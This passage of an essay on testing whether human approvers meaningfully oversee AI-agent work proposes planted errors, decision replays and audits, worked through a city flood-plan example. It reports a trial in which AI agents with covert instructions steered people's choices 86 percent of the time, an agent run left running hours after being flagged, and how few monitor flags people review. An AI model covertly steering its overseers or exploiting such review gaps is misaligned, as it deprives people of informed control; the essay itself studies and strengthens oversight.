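### Seeded errors for people who oversee AI

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands tested paid participants using a coding agent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has published a comparable test of the employees who oversee AI agents inside the companies that build them. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which has tested the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in records of agents' work.

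The researchers propose two ways to test human oversight with planted errors. The first measures the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, that get past both the monitors and the people. The second measures how many deliberately flawed proposals people override when making decisions that a company reserves for them, such as whether to approve a large training run. The researchers caution that both measures would probably overstate real performance, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. As precedents, they cite airport screening and US clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose known results are withheld from them alongside samples from real patients.

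Catching a problem is of little use if no one acts on it. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, but the company didn't stop the run for another 2.5 hours. Zhu and Cai likewise recommend measuring the quality of the intervention, the time and mental effort it takes, and whether the system recovers, as well as detection. In the city's test, someone should check that the tender stays closed when the official refuses.

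### Replaying a decision with a different brief

The city can replay an old decision to measure how far a sound-looking brief steers the approver, which seeded errors don't show. It gives 20 officials the same facts about a past project, then randomly assigns half of them a brief recommending a wall and the other half one recommending a basin. If 9 of the first 10 choose the wall but only 2 of the second 10 do, recommending the wall instead of the basin raised the wall's share by 70 percentage points. The city can also restore a discarded option or add a dissent to see whether either changes the choice.

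In a 2026 trial by Anthropic researchers that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose an option 86 percent of the time when the AI agents they worked with had covert instructions to favour it. Such a figure is most informative alongside how often people choose the same option when the agent favours a different one. Replays are also limited because nothing is at stake, and officials may remember how the real project turned out unless the city disguises it.

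### A second approver with the raw material

The city could give another official the agents' working logs instead of the brief and compare that official's decision with the approver's. If they differ, the brief may have hidden something, but competent people also disagree about the same evidence. To measure how often that happens, the city needs a third person who reads the logs too. Suppose that in 20 past cases, the two people who read the logs disagree with each other 4 times, while the approver, who read only the briefs, disagrees with each of them 9 times. The briefs then probably account for about 5 of those 9 disagreements.

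This test takes the most time, since reading five weeks of logs could take several days. It also can't reveal evidence the preparers never collected. The flood logs, for example, include no count of the residents who can't leave their homes.

### What past refusals changed

Records of past decisions are easier to study. Suppose an approver refused 12 plans in three years. Seven came back with better formatting and went through, three came back with a different design, and two never returned. At most five of the refusals changed an outcome, and the preparers might have abandoned some of those five plans anyway. The count also leaves out any effect the threat of refusal had on what preparers submitted.

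The defects that get past reviewers matter as much as the refusals. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies log, for samples of their AI-generated work, whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, which defects were found, when they were found and how severe they were. If reviewers found 6 defects and other people found 14 more after approval, the reviewers caught 30 percent of the known defects, and a smaller share of the total if others remain undiscovered.

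### Two questions after signing

The easiest test takes about two minutes. Just after signing, without looking at the brief, the approver names the best option she rejected and the strongest objection to the one she approved. The flood official might answer "the basin" and "the wall is expensive". An auditor who compared these answers with the logs would find the doubt about the ground, which the official hadn't mentioned, and could check whether it was in the brief. If it was, the official overlooked it, and if it wasn't, the preparers left it out.

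Good answers show that the approver knew of an alternative, but not that she would ever have chosen it. The test also becomes less useful once preparers expect it, because they can put both answers in a box at the top of every brief.

### The flood plan, redesigned

The following version of the flood plan moves most of the human effort to the stages before the signature. One reason to do this, from Mitchell and colleagues, is that reviewing only an AI system's outputs doesn't reliably catch its errors. The hours and delays are illustrative.

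| Stage | Who decides | What the city records | Staff hours | Added working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The council sets four measures: cost, property damage, stranded residents and flooding downstream | The measures, and which findings would make the official refuse | 12 | 5 |
| Evidence | A city engineer approves the list of data | Sources and known gaps | 6 | 2 |
| Options | The agents propose measures, and residents and the next town can add more | Every measure and who proposed it | 8 | 3 |
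| Cuts | The agents drop a measure only if another is at least as good on all four counts, and the official decides on any other cut | One line on each discarded measure | 3 | 1 |
| Disagreement | The agents vote blind, and the engineer decides whether a dispute needs a field test | Votes, and dissents in the agents' own words | 5 | 10 |
| Recommendation | The official accepts, amends or sends back the plan | Her reasons, the best rejected option and the strongest objection | 8 | 2 |
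| Commitment | The finance office caps spending before she signs | Early payments, contracts and announcements | 2 | 0 |

The redesign takes 44 hours of staff time and 23 working days, ten of them for test drilling under the eastern stretch. At 80 an hour, the staff time costs about 3,500, and the drilling costs 200,000. If the city loses an average of 1 million a year to floods while it waits for better protection, the delay costs another 92,000. In total, the redesign costs about 296,000, or 1 percent of the price of a 30 million wall. It pays for itself if it lowers by about one percentage point the chance of building a wall that fails.

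It also creates new approvals that can become formalities. A busy council might accept whatever four measures the water department suggests. The city could test this stage too by sending the council a draft list that leaves out stranded residents and seeing whether anyone asks about them.

### Which decisions deserve this much work

A full-time employee works about 1,700 hours a year, enough for 38 decisions of this kind. The city should keep the full process for decisions that are hard to reverse and that depend on values or on facts the preparers don't have. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to disclose a similar list of decisions the companies will never delegate to AI agents. In November 2026, Anthropic was considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but had not said which ones.

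People can examine only a small part of what AI agents do. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. If one incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewers would need nearly two years to check them all at that rate.

How much human review a system needs also depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. In a city with 10,000 cases a year, the first system would require 960 more reviews annually than the second.

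Many routine decisions are best made without a signature. Suppose a clerk approves 20,000 invoices a year that software has already matched to an order and a delivery record. At one minute each, this takes 333 hours and costs about 13,000. If 40 of the invoices are wrong, by 300 on average, and a test with planted errors shows that the clerk catches 10 percent of them, the approvals save 1,200.

The city should let the software pay these invoices, and say openly that it does. The head of finance would be responsible for the matching rule and any mistakes it causes. The clerk could audit 500 randomly chosen invoices a year, which would take about 83 hours at ten minutes each. If none of them is wrong, the true error rate is probably below 0.6 percent, by the same formula as for the official's 20 misses. Suppliers would need a quick way to dispute a payment.

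Removing the signature would also end the false reassurance that Green warns about, and the clerk would no longer take the blame for errors she had little chance of finding.

The best argument for keeping the signature is that suppliers may send more honest invoices if they think someone reads them. The city can test this by dropping the signature for a random half of its suppliers, telling them so, and auditing both halves equally for a year. The difference in audit results is a direct estimate of how much the approval helps, including by deterring dishonest invoices. Where the law requires a person to decide, the city can't run this trial and has to either make the review meaningful or reconsider the system.

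### Objections to testing

Reviewers can game these tests by learning what planted faults look like, as some airport screeners do. The city can make this harder by basing the faults on real past errors, having outsiders plant them and changing them often. It can also compare officials' test results with how the projects they approve turn out. If an official catches 80 percent of the faults in practice briefs, but the projects they approve keep running into problems already predicted in the logs, they have probably just learned to pass the test.

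A second objection is that reviewers resent being tested, and a resentful or frightened reviewer may do worse work. In airport screening, a low score can take someone off the job. An organisation that mainly wants to know whether a step works doesn't need individual scores. It can announce that tests will happen, tell reviewers as soon as they have met one, and report only the combined catch rate. The organisation won't learn which reviewers are weak, but if nearly everyone misses the same fault, the cause is probably the brief or the workload, which retraining individuals wouldn't fix.

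The hardest objection is that a catch rate doesn't measure judgement about values. Nobody can plant an error in a decision about how much flooding the next town should accept, because that decision has no agreed right answer. Two conscientious officials could decide it differently without either having failed.

A replay can still test whether the official's values affect her decision. The city asks her beforehand what matters most, then gives her two versions of an old case, several months apart and under different names, that differ only in that respect. If she says that stranded residents matter most but makes the same choice whether a wall leaves 40 or 400 of them without protection, either the number is too hard to find in the brief or she isn't using it. If her choice changes, her values affect her approval, though the test can't show whether they are the right values.
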